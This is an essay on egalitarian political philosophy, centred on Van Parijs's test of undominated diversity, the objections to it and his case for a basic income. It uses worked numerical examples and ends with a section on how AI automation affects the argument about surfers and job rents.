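Dworkin's reply about risk also applies here. If Bob would have chosen this policy before knowing his luck, a different one would have been worse for him, judged by his preferences at the time. The example also assumes that we can compare Andrea's welfare with Bob's, and Dworkin wanted a theory that doesn't rely on such comparisons. Still, it is hard to tell Bob that getting less money is compensation for a handicap. Fleurbaey imagines an observer who knows from the start how everyone's luck will turn out. This observer would have no reason to care what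 Bob might have wanted if he had been Andrea.

Roemer (1985), in *Equality of Talent*, goes further and argues that the only coherent form of resource equality is equality of welfare. In a 1986 version of his example, Bob gets less out of corn than Andrea because his body makes fewer endorphins. Someone who wants to equalize resources should presumably count endorphins as a resource. But if a hidden resource could explain any difference in what people get out of their goods, equalizing every resource would mean equalizing welfare. Roemer formalized this as a theorem using a consistency axiom.

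Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, objects to the axiom. The axiom requires two societies to divide their goods in the same way whenever the effects on welfare are the same, even if the goods are different and neither society has a hidden resource. In his view, only someone who already thought that welfare was all that mattered would accept this. We can count endorphins as a resource without counting a religion as one. A faith may burden its followers with guilt, but he finds it odd to compensate them for this as if it were bad luck, since they hold their beliefs because they think them right.

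This protects Dworkin's distinction between tastes and handicaps, but it doesn't solve the problem with the insurance. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs wanted to compare the endowments people actually have, and by that comparison even the policies tailored to Ada, Bela, Cai and Dora look wrong. Ada gets 6 and Bela gets 8, although they have the same trait, and all four people would rather be in Bela's position than in Ada's. Using the average level of cover avoids this, since Ada and Bela then get the same amount. Bela and Cai still envy others, but for opposite reasons, since Bela thinks a gap of 4 is too small and Cai thinks it is too large. Van Parijs proposed a weaker test, undominated diversity, which a distribution fails only when everyone agrees about who is worse off.

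## Undominated diversity, from Ackerman to Van Parijs, 1980–1995

Van Parijs took the name of his test from Bruce Ackerman, an American law professor who had applied it to genes in *Social Justice in the Liberal State* (1980). Ackerman imagined travelers on a spaceship who are about to settle an empty planet. Its only resource is manna, which they can turn into anything they like, but there isn't enough to satisfy everyone. They must agree on how to divide it, and anyone who claims a share must give a reason when another traveler challenges the claim.

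Ackerman defined liberalism as a position of neutrality, according to an essay on his book in The New York Review of Books. Travelers may not justify their claims to manna by arguing that their own conception of the good is better than someone else's, or that they are simply superior people. This makes it hard to defend taking more than others get. For example, a traveler who wants a double share to build a temple can't argue that worship is worth more than sailing.

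Genes are a harder case because nobody can divide and distribute them. Suppose one person has sharp eyesight and poor hearing, and another has the reverse. A painter would prefer the first endowment and a musician the second, so neither of the two people could demand compensation without arguing that one of those lives is worth more than the other. Ackerman called this situation undominated diversity. But if one person's genes are better than another's under every conception of the good held in the society, the second person can object without favoring any of those conceptions. The first has no neutral reply, and Ackerman thought the second was entitled to extra help.

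### From genes to whole endowments

Van Parijs (1990), in *Equal Endowments as Undominated Diversity*, asked how egalitarians should state their ideal once they accept that people differ in both tastes and talents. He argued against Dworkin's insurance schemes and proposed a generalized version of Ackerman's idea instead. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), he gave undominated diversity its own chapter, between the chapters on basic income and jobs.

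Van Parijs's version compares people's whole endowments. If we compared only genes, a blind millionaire would have a claim against a sighted person who owned nothing, while someone blinded in an accident at 30 would have no claim, since their genes are fine. Counting money and acquired traits as well avoids both results. It also allows money to make up for a trait that nobody can transfer.

To state the test formally, let *x* be a person's money and *t* their trait. A division passes if, for every pair of people *i* and *j*, there is at least one person *k* for whom

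$$(x_i, t_i) \succeq_k (x_j, t_j),$$

where the symbol ≽ with the subscript *k* means "at least as good as, by *k*'s own conception of the good". Person *k* can be *i*, *j* or anyone else in the society. The division fails if there are two people such that everyone, without exception, prefers the second person's endowment to the first's. A single person who is indifferent between the two is enough for that pair to pass.

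No-envy requires *k* to be *i*, so each person must find their own endowment at least as good as everyone else's. An envy-free division therefore always passes Van Parijs's test. If people want more of every good, a division that passes can't contain goods dominance, because everyone would prefer the larger bundle. So undominated diversity is weaker than no-envy and stronger than the absence of goods dominance. Fleurbaey and Maniquet describe a family of tests, which Iturbe and Nieto proposed in 1996, that differ in how many people must agree that someone is worse off before that person has a complaint. The test is no-envy if the person's own opinion is enough, and undominated diversity if the whole population has to agree.

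Van Parijs interpreted his test as a condition of potential envy-freedom. Bela may envy Cai, but if someone else in the society prefers Bela's endowment to Cai's, Bela would have nothing to envy in Cai if Bela shared that person's conception of the good.

The test compares endowments one pair at a time, which makes it weaker than it may sound. Suppose three people have the same amount of money but different scores for strength and memory: (12, 4), (4, 12) and (7, 7). Half the society counts each point of strength double, and the other half counts each point of memory double. The first half values the three endowments at 28, 20 and 21, and the second half at 20, 28 and 21. Nobody ranks (7, 7) first, but it passes the test because the first half prefers it to (4, 12) and the second half prefers it to (12, 4). The person who has it therefore gets no compensation, even though they would envy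 somebody under either conception of the good.

Van Parijs also considered his test consistent with Sen's capability approach, though more specific. Sen ranked one bundle above another only when every admissible weighting agreed, but he didn't settle which weightings to admit. Undominated diversity admits the ones that members of the society hold. In the four-person example, these weightings are 1 and 3, and no official has to justify them.

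### How much compensation the test requires

Suppose person *i* lacks a trait, such as good hearing, that person *j* has. Let *m*(*k*) be the smallest amount of extra money for which person *k* would accept lacking it, and let *g* be how much more money *i* has than *j*. Then *k* finds *i*'s endowment at least as good as *j*'s whenever *g* is at least *m*(*k*). Everyone prefers *j*'s endowment if *g* is below *m*(*k*) for every *k*, which is the same as saying

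$$g < \min_k m(k).$$

To pass the test, society has to raise *g* until it reaches the smallest *m*(*k*) in the population, and it can stop there.

Suppose three people would accept deafness for 4,000, 15,000 and 90,000 a year. If a deaf person receives 3,999, all three would still rather hear. At 4,000 the first is indifferent, and the deaf person's claim is satisfied, even if the deaf person is the one who would want 90,000.

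There is also an upper limit, because if *g* is above the largest *m*(*k*), everyone prefers *i*'s endowment and *j* has a complaint. Any amount between the smallest and the largest *m*(*k*) passes, so the range is exactly as wide as the disagreement. When people with new ways of life join a society, the smallest *m*(*k*) can fall but never rise. Greater diversity of this kind therefore lowers the compensation this test requires or leaves it unchanged.

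Having several disadvantages at once limits this effect. Suppose one member of a society would accept poor sight for 2 units of money and poor mobility for 6, while everyone else would want 6 for poor sight and 2 for poor mobility. Someone with only one of these problems must get at least 2. But everyone would want 8 for having both, whichever they think is worse, so a person with both must get at least 8, twice the sum of the two separate minimums.

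The smallest *m*(*k*) can also depend on how rich the society is. In the four-person example, each level of the trait is worth a fixed amount of money, so the required gap would stay the same however large the fund became. But someone might think that poor health takes away a fifth of the value of whatever money buys. This person would want 25% more money to make up for it, which is an extra 5,000 compared with a healthy life on 20,000, or 50,000 compared with a healthy life on 200,000. If everyone thought poor health took away at least a fifth, the compensation owed would have to grow with incomes.

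### The four-person example

As under no-envy, people with the same trait level must receive the same amount of money. That leaves only the gap *g* to decide, which is how much more Ada and Bela each get than Cai and Dora. The smallest *m*(*k*) is 2, for Ada and Cai, and the largest is 6, for Bela and Dora.

| Gap | Shares of Ada, Bela, Cai, Dora | Who finds Ada's endowment at least as good as Cai's | Who finds Cai's endowment at least as good as Ada's | Result |
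|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | nobody | all four | fails |
| 2 | 6, 6, 4, 4 | Ada, Cai | all four | passes |
| 4 | 7, 7, 3, 3 | Ada, Cai | Bela, Dora | passes |
| 6 | 8, 8, 2, 2 | all four | Bela, Dora | passes |
| 8 | 9, 9, 1, 1 | all four | nobody | fails |

Every gap from 2 to 6 passes Van Parijs's test, including the gap of 4 produced by Dworkin's average level of cover. The test rules out both the equal split and overcompensation. No division satisfies no-envy here, and goods dominance rules out little beyond equal shares and a gap in the wrong direction.

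The fund has to be large enough to meet the test. With a fund of 4, Ada and Bela could receive 2 each and the others nothing, which just meets it. With less than 4, even giving all the money to Ada and Bela would leave everyone preferring Cai's endowment. Fleurbaey and Maniquet give a general condition that guarantees a solution, and in this example any fund of at least 6 satisfies it.

The title of Van Parijs's 1990 paper presents undominated diversity as a kind of equality between endowments, but it isn't equality in the ordinary sense. Ada's endowment passes the test against Cai's at a gap of 3 and also at a gap of 4, and by the small-improvement argument it can't be equal to Cai's in both cases. In both cases, the four people don't agree about who is worse off. Van Parijs thought that an egalitarian who respects everyone's conception of the good can't ask for more than this. The test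 doesn't determine which division in the range to choose.

### Whose judgments count

A single person's ranking can defeat a claim, so it matters whose rankings count. Van Parijs counted a ranking only if it was genuine, informed and available to others in the society.

A genuine ranking is one the person would act on. Cai has a reason to report a false one. If Cai claimed a weight of 1/2 instead of 1, the smallest *m*(*k*) would appear to be 1, and the required gap would shrink from 2 to 1. If the gap were set at this minimum, Cai's share would rise from 4 to 4.5. Ada couldn't cancel this by exaggerating in the other direction, because the required gap depends only on the smallest *m*(*k*).

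An informed ranking reflects what life with the endowment is like. Someone who has never thought about how deaf people find work or follow a conversation may say that deafness would hardly bother them, but their opinion is weak evidence about whether a deaf person has a claim.

The requirement that a ranking be available follows from the idea of potential envy-freedom. Suppose the members of a closed sect regard blindness as a blessing, for reasons that make sense only to someone raised in the sect. A blind person outside the sect couldn't come to share this view, so it gives them no reason to stop envying people who can see, and Van Parijs would not let it cancel the blind person's claim to compensation. He would count the opinion of a neighbor who cares little about sight because they are devoted to music, since other people can understand that life and might adopt it. Without some restriction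 like this, one person with very unusual preferences could deprive everyone else of compensation.

These conditions make the test less neutral than the formula suggests. Someone has to decide how much a person must know, and when a way of life is too remote to count. But these questions are different from the question of which way of life is best. A court could find that Cai was lying about the weight without taking a view on how much the trait matters.

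### Real freedom and the largest basic income

Undominated diversity is one part of the larger theory in *Real Freedom for All*. According to *Justifying Basic Income* (1996), a review of the book, its three main arguments are that real freedom for all is the right goal for the left, that a universal basic income at the highest sustainable level, with some modifications, is the best way to reach it, and that capitalism can support a higher basic income than socialism can.

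In *Unjust inequalities*, Van Parijs (2021) describes real freedom as the actual capacity, and not just the right, to do whatever one might wish to do. Everyone may have the right to buy a farm, but someone without money is not really free to do so. The word "might" is important because if freedom meant being able to do what one already wants, a slave could become free by learning to want nothing except obedience.

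In the 1995 book, a free society must enforce people's rights, let each person own themselves, and give those with the fewest opportunities as many as possible. The last requirement resembles Rawls's difference principle, but it applies to real freedom rather than to an index of primary goods. Van Parijs also drops Rawls's separate principle of fair equality of opportunity.

Cash fits this goal because people can use it to live in many different ways. Basic income has no work requirement, so recipients can afford to turn down a bad job. It also has no means test, so they can keep it while doing a job that pays little but is pleasant or teaches them something. Van Parijs (2015), in *Real Freedom for all Women (and Men)*, argues that basic income helps people in a weak position more by increasing their bargaining power, since it gives them more ways out of a job or relationship, than by raising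 their purchasing power.

Equal cash gives people equal real freedom only if they are equally able to use it. Society must therefore first pay enough targeted compensation to achieve undominated diversity, then spend the rest on the largest possible basic income.

This order of priority selects one division in the four-person example. Since everyone receives the basic income, it can't be larger than the smallest share. The remaining money goes to Ada and Bela as compensation:

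| Gap | Basic income for each of the four | Compensation for Ada and Bela, each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 |

The basic income is largest at a gap of 2, so Van Parijs's theory selects shares of 6, 6, 4 and 4. More generally, suppose a government can distribute *R* per person, a share *s* of the population has a trait that calls for compensation, and *m* is the smallest *m*(*k*). The highest possible basic income is then

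$$b = R - s\,m.$$

Here *R* is 5, *s* is one half and *m* is 2, so the basic income is 4. If many people had a disadvantage that everyone thought was severe, *s* × *m* could use up the whole budget and leave nothing for a basic income.

Bela has the most to complain about in this result. With shares of 6, 6, 4 and 4, Bela would need 4 more units of money to stop envying Cai. Bela gets the amount Ada would ask for, although Bela minds the same trait three times as much. At a gap of 6, Cai would instead need 4 more units to stop envying Ada. We can't choose between these two divisions by looking at who envies whom, or how strongly. Choosing the first requires a further judgment that, once no endowment is worse in everyone's eyes, a payment to everyone should come before a larger payment to some. Someone who thought the remaining doubt should benefit people with the lower trait level could accept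 the same test and choose the second.

### What "sustainable" means

Raising the tax rate can reduce revenue, because people may work, save or invest less. Suppose taxable income per person is 100 with no tax and 100(1 − *t*) at a tax rate of *t*. Revenue per person is then 100*t*(1 − *t*), which peaks at 25 when the rate is 50% and falls to 16 when the rate is 80%. The highest sustainable basic income in this case requires the 50% rate, even though a higher rate would leave incomes more equal.

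Van Parijs accepts the inequality that remains because, he argues, reducing it further would make the people with the least real freedom worse off. He compares it to a college's practice of feeding its rowing team better than its other students, partly to reward the rowers for winning and partly to give them the strength to win.

According to the Oxford Research Encyclopedia's *Basic Income* (2022), Van Parijs's standard of sustainability also includes ecological effects. He wants the standard to apply to the whole world and to future generations, so a payment fails it if a country could finance that payment only by using up resources that later generations will need. The resulting basic income may be above or below subsistence, depending on how productive the society is. In 2001 Van Parijs wrote that all the richer countries could already afford one above subsistence.

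In his 2021 essay, Van Parijs wants a significant part of the payment to take the form of health care, lifelong education and safe public spaces rather than cash. He would also give less to children and more to pensioners. He warns that income is a good stand-in for real freedom only where there is little discrimination, since money doesn't help much if landlords and employers turn people away because of their skin color.

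### Jobs and inheritances as shared assets

Rawls and Van Parijs disagreed about whether people who work should pay for people who could work but would rather not. Rawls wrote in 1988 that people who spend their days surfing at Malibu should have to provide for themselves. Van Parijs responded in a 1991 article, "Why Surfers Should be Fed".

Van Parijs imagined two people, Crazy and Lazy, with equal talents and equal claims to the land they live on. Crazy wants a high income and would like to farm more than half of the land. Lazy wants free time and needs very little land. If Lazy lets Crazy use the rest of Lazy's half, it seems fair for Crazy to pay rent. Lazy then lives off the value of the land Lazy gave up rather than off Crazy's work. Van Parijs sees basic income as rent of this kind, which society pays everyone for their equal share of what nobody has earned.

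Inherited wealth is one such asset. People who receive a house or a company from their parents have done nothing to produce it, just as nobody produced the land that Crazy and Lazy share. A tax on gifts and bequests could therefore help fund the basic income. The rate should be whichever one sustainably raises the most money. A 100% tax might raise very little, since people would have less reason to save or leave anything behind. But Van Parijs didn't want to rely on inheritance alone.

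His more surprising claim is that jobs are assets too. Economists such as Joseph Stiglitz and George Akerlof showed that employers may have good reasons to pay more than the wage at which everyone who wants a job could find one. Workers who earn more than they could elsewhere work harder because they fear losing their jobs. If many employers pay these higher wages, some people remain unemployed even though they have the same skills as those with jobs and would gladly work for less.

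Suppose 100 people with the same skills and tastes compete for 90 identical jobs. Each job pays 30,000 a year, but any of the 100 would do it for 22,000. Economists call the remaining 8,000 a rent, a payment above the amount needed to get someone to do the work. The 90 who happen to have jobs receive it, and the other 10 get nothing.

Van Parijs proposed treating these scarce jobs like Crazy and Lazy's land. If each of the 100 people gets a tradable claim to nine-tenths of a job, anyone who wants to work must buy another tenth from someone who doesn't. At a price of 8,000 for a whole job, people are equally happy to buy or sell. A worker pays 800 for the missing tenth and keeps 29,200, while a person without a job sells nine-tenths for 7,200.

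A tax and a basic income can produce the same outcome without any trade in claims. A tax of 8,000 on each of the 90 jobs raises 720,000, enough to pay each of the 100 people 7,200. A worker ends up with 30,000 − 8,000 + 7,200 = 29,200, and a person without a job has 7,200. The surfer gets an equal share of the value of the jobs and has no claim to more.

In real labor markets, however, people differ in skills and in how much they like working, so the rents differ too, and no tax office can measure each one. A tax that took the whole rent would also remove employers' reason for paying it, since workers would no longer fear losing their jobs. Van Parijs therefore supports general taxes on income and wealth, at predictable rates that finance the highest sustainable basic income. In his 2021 essay he goes further and argues that the bulk of most people's income can be regarded as a gift, because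 it depends on personal and social circumstances they did nothing to bring about. People who work still keep a larger gift after tax than people who don't.

The larger the rents, the larger the basic income this argument can justify. If most of a high salary pays for effort, training or unpleasant conditions, taxing it heavily takes more from the worker than the value of a scarce job. Van Parijs's account is plausible for someone with a well-paid, pleasant job that a hundred qualified applicants wanted, but less so for a night-shift cleaner who could find the same work anywhere.

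Some critics find Van Parijs's theory too egalitarian. He thinks their most serious objection appeals to reciprocity, the idea that people who share in the benefits of cooperation should contribute to it. He answers that reciprocity applies to joint projects, which people enter with the assets they are already entitled to, and that society has to divide those assets fairly before anyone can say who owes what to whom. He admits that the line between such projects and the institutions that divide the assets is not as sharp as he would like.

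People can support a basic income without accepting any of this. In *Philippe Van Parijs Replies*, a response to his critics, Van Parijs points out that evidence on social and economic trends persuaded Robert Goodin and Katherine McFate to advocate one, although their view of justice seems close to that of two of the critics. People can also accept undominated diversity but reject the priority he gives to basic income, which would leave every gap from 2 to 6 open in the four-person example.

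## Objections to undominated diversity, and replies, from the 1990s

Under undominated diversity, one person's ranking can cancel another's claim to compensation. In *Self-ownership and equality*, Vallentyne (1997) refers to universal dominance, which is what the test looks for, and finds Van Parijs's account of compensation plausible. Other readers thought a claim should not need universal agreement.

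### Eli, who doesn't mind

Suppose a fifth person, Eli (not the Eli who bid for computing time), joins the four-person society. Eli has trait level 3, like Cai and Dora, but gives the trait a weight of 0. The fund grows from 20 to 25, so an equal split still gives everyone 5.

With equal shares, the original four all preferred Cai's situation to Ada's. Eli is indifferent, valuing Ada's at 5 + 1 × 0 = 5 and Cai's at 5 + 3 × 0 = 5. A pair passes if even one person is indifferent, so the equal split now meets the test.

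If Eli had given the trait a weight of 1, the test would still have required a gap of 2. Under Van Parijs's priority for the basic income, Ada and Bela would have received 6.2 each and the other three 4.2 each. Because Eli is indifferent to the trait, Ada and Bela each receive 1.2 less, although their health and their views of its value are unchanged. Eli receives 0.8 more.

Van Parijs replies that a ranking counts only if it is genuine, informed and available to others. Whether this helps Ada depends on why Eli is indifferent. Suppose the trait is mobility. If Eli is lying, or belongs to a sect whose reasons nobody outside it can follow, the ranking does not count. But Eli could be a scholar who spends every day in one room with books, once spent a year in a wheelchair, and found that it made no difference. Anyone can understand that life, and some might take it up. This ranking counts,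 so Ada and Bela get no compensation.

Some deaf people regard deafness as belonging to a community with its own language, and would not want a cure. They know what deafness is like, and they have explained their reasons in print. If one of them would choose deafness over hearing at the same income, then under undominated diversity a music teacher who goes deaf at 50 gets no compensation.

Murray (2010), in *Balancing Choice and Circumstance*, considers someone who can do everything they want without hands or feet. Van Parijs would not let this person cancel everyone else's claim to compensation, because nobody could reasonably see the condition as an advantage. Murray objects that Van Parijs never defines "reasonable". A weak standard would let one person's conception of the good override the claims of many. Murray argues that a standard strong enough to prevent this would have to produce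 results much like those of Dworkin's insurance, which at least has a procedure for reaching them.

Insurance is less sensitive to Eli because it uses an average. Eli would buy no cover, which would lower the average gap from 4 to 3.2, whereas the smallest gap that passes Van Parijs's test would fall from 2 to 0.

Murray's dilemma is slightly too simple, since a court can discount liars and uninformed people without deciding how anyone should live. But to discount the scholar, the court would have to decide that mobility matters more than the scholar thinks. Van Parijs wanted to keep officials from making that kind of judgment, so his reply fails in the case where Ada most needs it.

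### Requiring more than one dissenter

An obvious repair is to let a claim lapse only when several people find the claimant's endowment at least as good. The tests that Iturbe and Nieto proposed in 1996 vary this number. In Eli's society, the amounts of money for which people would accept the lower trait level are 0 for Eli, 2 for Ada and Cai, and 6 for Bela and Dora. If the same rule applies to complaints about too much compensation, the results are:

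| Dissenters needed to cancel a claim | Gaps that pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 6 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 |
| 3 | exactly 2 |
| 4 or 5 | none |

Requiring two dissenters removes Eli's veto and restores the old range. Requiring four makes the test impossible to pass, because Ada and Bela would have a claim at every gap below 6, and the other three would have one at every gap above 2.

Claims can also form a cycle, because the preference of a large majority, unlike unanimous preference, need not be transitive. Among three people with endowments A, B and C, two can prefer A to B, two B to C, and two C to A, so that everyone has a claim against somebody. A high threshold makes this unlikely. If 99% of people must agree before anyone has a claim, a cycle requires at least 100 different endowments and a very odd distribution of preferences.

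It is harder to decide how many dissenters to require. A threshold below one thousand would let a thousand scholars with Eli's outlook cancel Ada's claim, while a higher one would ignore a community of that size even if its view of the trait was as thoughtful as anyone's. Still, a threshold of about 1% seems better than giving everyone a veto. It is less neutral towards very small minorities, but it doesn't make a disabled person's income depend on one contented scholar.

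### Why larger societies owe less

The compensation owed for a disadvantage tends to fall as a population grows, because a newcomer can lower the smallest *m*(*k*), the least amount for which anyone would accept the disadvantage, but cannot raise it.

As an extreme case, suppose *n* people each choose between two endowments by tossing a fair coin. The probability that they all choose the same one is

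$$2^{1-n},$$

the same formula as for goods dominance among independent holdings, with people in place of goods. It gives 1/8 for four people and less than one in 500,000 for twenty. Van Parijs avoided long lists of goods on which one bundle had to win every time, but he needs a long list of people to agree.

Real people don't toss coins about deafness, and nearly all of those who can hear would rather go on hearing. But even very rare exceptions matter. Suppose one person in a million would accept some disadvantage for no money at all, and that such people turn up independently:

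| Population | Probability that nobody would accept it for free |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 1 million | 37% |
| 10 million | 0.005% |
| 8 billion | practically zero |

A town would almost certainly owe compensation for this disadvantage, and the world as a whole would almost certainly owe none. People with two such disadvantages are better protected. If attitudes to the two were independent, only one person in a million million would accept both for free, and the probability of finding such a person among 8 billion is below 1%. (The attitudes may well go together, though, since a person who likes to sit and think might mind neither.)

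The test can rule out even claims about money. There is probably a monk somewhere who sincerely wants no more than 10,000 a year, even to give away. He considers 10,000 and 10 million equally good, so under the test a healthy person with 10,000 has no claim against an equally healthy multimillionaire. Van Parijs can reply that his theory distributes money mainly through the basic income, but then the test plays almost no part in distributing it.

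This is awkward for Van Parijs, who holds that real freedom for all must apply worldwide. According to Birnbaum's *Real-Libertarianism, Structural Injustice and the Democratic Ideal* (2004), Van Parijs also allowed communities to apply undominated diversity locally. This prevents a distant monk's values from cancelling claims in Belgium, but it makes compensation depend on borders. Suppose the smallest *m*(*k*) for poor sight is 5 in one country and 2 in its neighbor. If the countries merged, the required gap would fall to 2 everywhere, and people with poor sight in the first country would lose 3 even though nobody's eyesight or values had changed.

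The condition that a ranking must be available to others also protects less as people learn more about each other. A documentary, for example, may make monastic life understandable to outsiders who once found it incomprehensible. It would be strange for a blind person to lose income because more people understood monastic life.

If the threshold is set as a share of the population, compensation no longer depends on the population's size. It still depends on diversity, since a society where 2% of people don't mind a disadvantage will owe less than one where everyone minds it. Dependence on diversity is more defensible than dependence on size, because Van Parijs always meant compensation to reflect what people value.

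### Who keeps the money when people disagree?

In the original example, when the gap is 3, Ada and Cai think people with the lower trait level are better off, while Bela and Dora think they are worse off. Bela can fairly ask why this disagreement should end Bela's claim, since it doesn't show that Bela and Cai are equally well off.

Van Parijs gave two reasons for stopping the transfer, in a 2003 passage that Birnbaum quotes. He thought it would be odd to take money from one person and give it to another when both think the second is already better off, and odd to compensate one person but not another with an identical endowment. He concluded that only a rule of unanimity avoids both problems.

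In the original example, the reasons are good. Raising the gap from 3 to 4 would mean taking money from Cai to pay Ada, although both already prefer Ada's situation. Paying only Bela would avoid this, but Ada has the same trait level as Bela.

But they don't support Eli's veto. With equal shares, Ada and Bela both prefer Eli's situation to their own. Eli thinks a transfer is pointless, but no one who would receive it agrees. A rule that stops compensation when at least one person on each side thinks the recipients are already as well off avoids both oddities. In Eli's society, that rule would require a gap of at least 2, the same as if Eli minded the trait as much as Ada does.

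This alternative can rule out every possible division. In a society with only Bela and Cai, Bela would have a claim at any gap below 6 and Cai at any gap above 2, so no division would pass. Undominated diversity avoids this deadlock by letting either person's opinion cancel the other's claim. Van Parijs therefore had a practical reason to prefer unanimity, but unanimity isn't the only rule that treats like endowments alike and avoids pointless transfers.

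The outcome also depends on who holds the money at the start. If the fund starts out equally divided among the four people, correcting only unanimous complaints leads to a gap of 2, and Cai gets 4. If Ada and Bela start with 9 each and Cai and Dora with 1 each, the same policy stops at a gap of 6, and Cai gets 2. "Leave things as they are" cannot be applied to a fund that a society has yet to divide.

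Van Parijs chooses the gap of 2 because he gives priority to the largest possible basic income. That is a positive reason, and people can argue about it. Lack of agreement alone is not a reason to favor Cai over Bela, and a government that cites it as one wrongly assumes that if we can't rank the options, nobody has lost anything.

Van Parijs did not treat the test as absolute either. Murray quotes his suggestion that society should not make an "imperceptible" improvement to a dominated endowment at the cost of a "massive" shrinking of others. Most people would accept this exception, but to apply it, someone has to judge how large an improvement is, and people who weigh a trait differently will disagree about that. For example, Bela may very much welcome a small gain in mobility that Eli would find imperceptible.

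### Preferences formed under unjust norms

A ranking can be genuine, informed and easy to understand, and still result from injustice. Birnbaum makes this point about gender. Suppose employers offer women 24,000 for work that pays men 30,000. Many women object, but a woman who grew up among people who thought a wife's career unimportant may sincerely find her situation as good as a man's. Because her view is common enough for anyone to understand, the women who object lose their claims.

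Van Parijs had argued that more discrimination makes some people's endowments more likely to be dominated, and so directs more money to them. Birnbaum objects that this makes the victims' claims depend on current attitudes. If a norm has taught people to accept a lower position, they don't make the complaints that the test needs, so discrimination looks least serious where people have learned to accept it most fully.

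The test can miss discrimination even in a society where everyone hates it. Van Parijs compares whole endowments, so an advantage in one respect can make up for a disadvantage in another. If employers refuse to promote a brilliant, healthy engineer because she is a woman, many people may still prefer her endowment to that of an untalented man in poor health. Birnbaum points out that her talent does not make the refusal less wrong.

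Paying the engineer would not stop the employers anyway. Birnbaum distinguishes policies that prevent an injustice from policies that compensate for it afterward, and argues that Van Parijs relies too much on the second. A basic income could make it easier for some women to leave bad jobs and marriages. Without other measures, it could also lead more women than men to give up paid work, which would reduce the number of women in senior positions and strengthen the expectation that women do the caring. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, whose work Birnbaum draws on, called such a payment "hush money". Van Parijs agreed that some women would use the money to work fewer hours, but doubted that working forty hours a week under a boss was liberating.

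Van Parijs's 2015 reply to critics deals more directly with where preferences come from. He argues that people choose neither their genes nor their early upbringing. A woman may regard time with her children as part of who she is and still object to the income she loses by it. On Dworkin's view that people must bear the consequences of whatever they identify with, she would have no valid complaint. Van Parijs would consider the way of life and the lost income separately, so nobody has to tell her that her wish to be with her children is false.

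That is a good answer to Dworkin, but it doesn't fix undominated diversity. If another woman doesn't mind the burden, her ranking still counts. And Van Parijs agrees that people must bear the consequences of some of their preferences, so someone still has to distinguish unfair burdens from ordinary ones.

One could instead disregard every preference that unjust norms have influenced, but few preferences about work and family would remain. People also disagree about which norms are unjust. Birnbaum notes that some people regard all gender roles as arbitrary constraints, while for others some version of those roles is central to their identity.

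A separate rule against discrimination is simpler. Van Parijs came close to this in 2021, when he accepted that equal dignity supports a ban on discrimination, for reasons that don't reduce to real freedom. Birnbaum doesn't reject undominated diversity but suggests that people may be asking too much of it, since it was odd to deal with prejudice and disability under one principle. He also admits that equal opportunity at work could require enormous spending on schooling and supervision, and that people who care little for careers could ask why their own aims get no such help. It is still hard to say how far to go beyond banning discrimination, but the ban itself doesn't require a unanimous complaint.

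### Should the surfer get a share?

Undominated diversity compares people's talents and resources, regardless of how they use them. A surfer and a nurse with the same talents and money satisfy it. The dispute over people who choose not to work is therefore about the basic income that Van Parijs would pay from the rest of the budget.

If the difference principle measures advantage only by income and wealth, someone who surfs all day and earns nothing is among the least advantaged and has a claim to support. Rawls answered this by treating leisure as a primary good, in a remark about the surfers off Malibu that *Why Surfers Should Not Matter* (2023) traces to a footnote in his 1988 article. A person who is unwilling to work has a standard working day of extra leisure, which Rawls stipulated was worth as much as the whole share of the least advantaged. If the poorest full-time workers earn 20,000,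 the surfer already has the equivalent in free time.

Rawls avoids paying the surfer by choosing one exchange rate between time and money for everybody. But that rate is another index weight, and people disagree about it. Eight free hours are worth more than 20,000 to some people and very little to others, including some who have just retired.

Another defense of paying the surfer appeals to envy. Birnbaum explains that a surfer may want a lawyer's salary without wanting the lawyer's whole life. In a society with a decent basic income, the lawyer could also choose to surf, so a lawyer who keeps working shows that they don't prefer the surfer's life. Van Donselaar poses a harder case, in which the surfer faces none of the usual obstacles to work and could easily get a well-paid part-time job that leaves plenty of days for the beach.

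Midtgaard argues in *Ambition-Sensitivity and an Unconditional Basic Income* (2000) that Van Parijs's own commitments don't make a basic income a requirement of justice. One of these commitments is ambition-sensitivity, the idea that people's shares should reflect their own ambitions and choices. Midtgaard sees a serious tension between this idea and an unconditional payment. If two people have equal talents and equal chances, and one works while the other surfs, a tax that moves money from the worker to the surfer responds only to their choices.

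Van Parijs's account of jobs as assets removes the tension only if the tax takes no more than the rent from a scarce job.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Should surfers be ostracized?*, adds an objection about society as a whole. Any one worker could have chosen to surf, but if all of them had, there would be no income to tax. The payment is feasible only because some people do necessary tasks that most people dislike equally, which Birnbaum calls structural exploitation.

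Van Parijs answers such worries partly by leaving reciprocity to social life. He writes in his 2021 essay that people who serve others deserve esteem and people who think only of themselves deserve contempt, but that distributing either isn't the job of institutions. Birnbaum sees a problem with relying on a work ethos to keep a high basic income affordable. An ethos strong enough to keep people working despite heavy taxes takes away much of the freedom the payment was supposed to provide, but if the ethos is weak, the exploitation objection applies again. In an economy that needs a lot of unpleasant human work, this is a strong case against a very high basic income.

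### If machines did most of the work

The exploitation objection is much weaker if AI does the unpleasant work. Nobody would then have to clean offices at night to support the surfer, and a person who can't find anything useful to do is not refusing to contribute. Some disliked tasks would probably remain, perhaps in nursing or emergency repair, but a rich society could pay very well for them. If wages were a tenth of total output, doubling them all would take only another tenth of output.

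Van Parijs's argument from scarce jobs would weaken too, because there would be far less job rent to share even though jobs would be scarcer. In the earlier example, taxing the rents of 90 jobs at 8,000 a job paid each of 100 people 7,200. If only 10 jobs were left at the same wage, the same tax would pay each person 800. The surfer's claim, like everyone else's, would then have to rest mainly on income from machines, land and other assets.

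The complaint about reciprocity would then come from the owners. Some would say they took risks and built the systems that everyone else lives on. One reply is that they built them with knowledge inherited from earlier generations. Birnbaum quotes the political economist Gar Alperovitz, who compares today's technological progress to a pebble on a mountain of earlier achievements. But Van Parijs doesn't think that inherited knowledge justifies a basic income by itself, because one person's use of it leaves it available to everyone else. He bases the claim to a basic income on assets that some people control and others therefore can't use, which would include data centers but not published proofs.

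This distinction affects which incomes a society could tax without facing the old objection. In Vallentyne's summary, Van Parijs denies that people have a claim to the benefits of their brute luck, or a right to pass on the resulting wealth untaxed. An heir with a large holding in AI companies would therefore have little to complain about if taxed. But an engineer who spent ten years designing a better chip has contributed far more than the surfer, and a tax that took the reward for that effort would face the same objection as a tax on the nurse.

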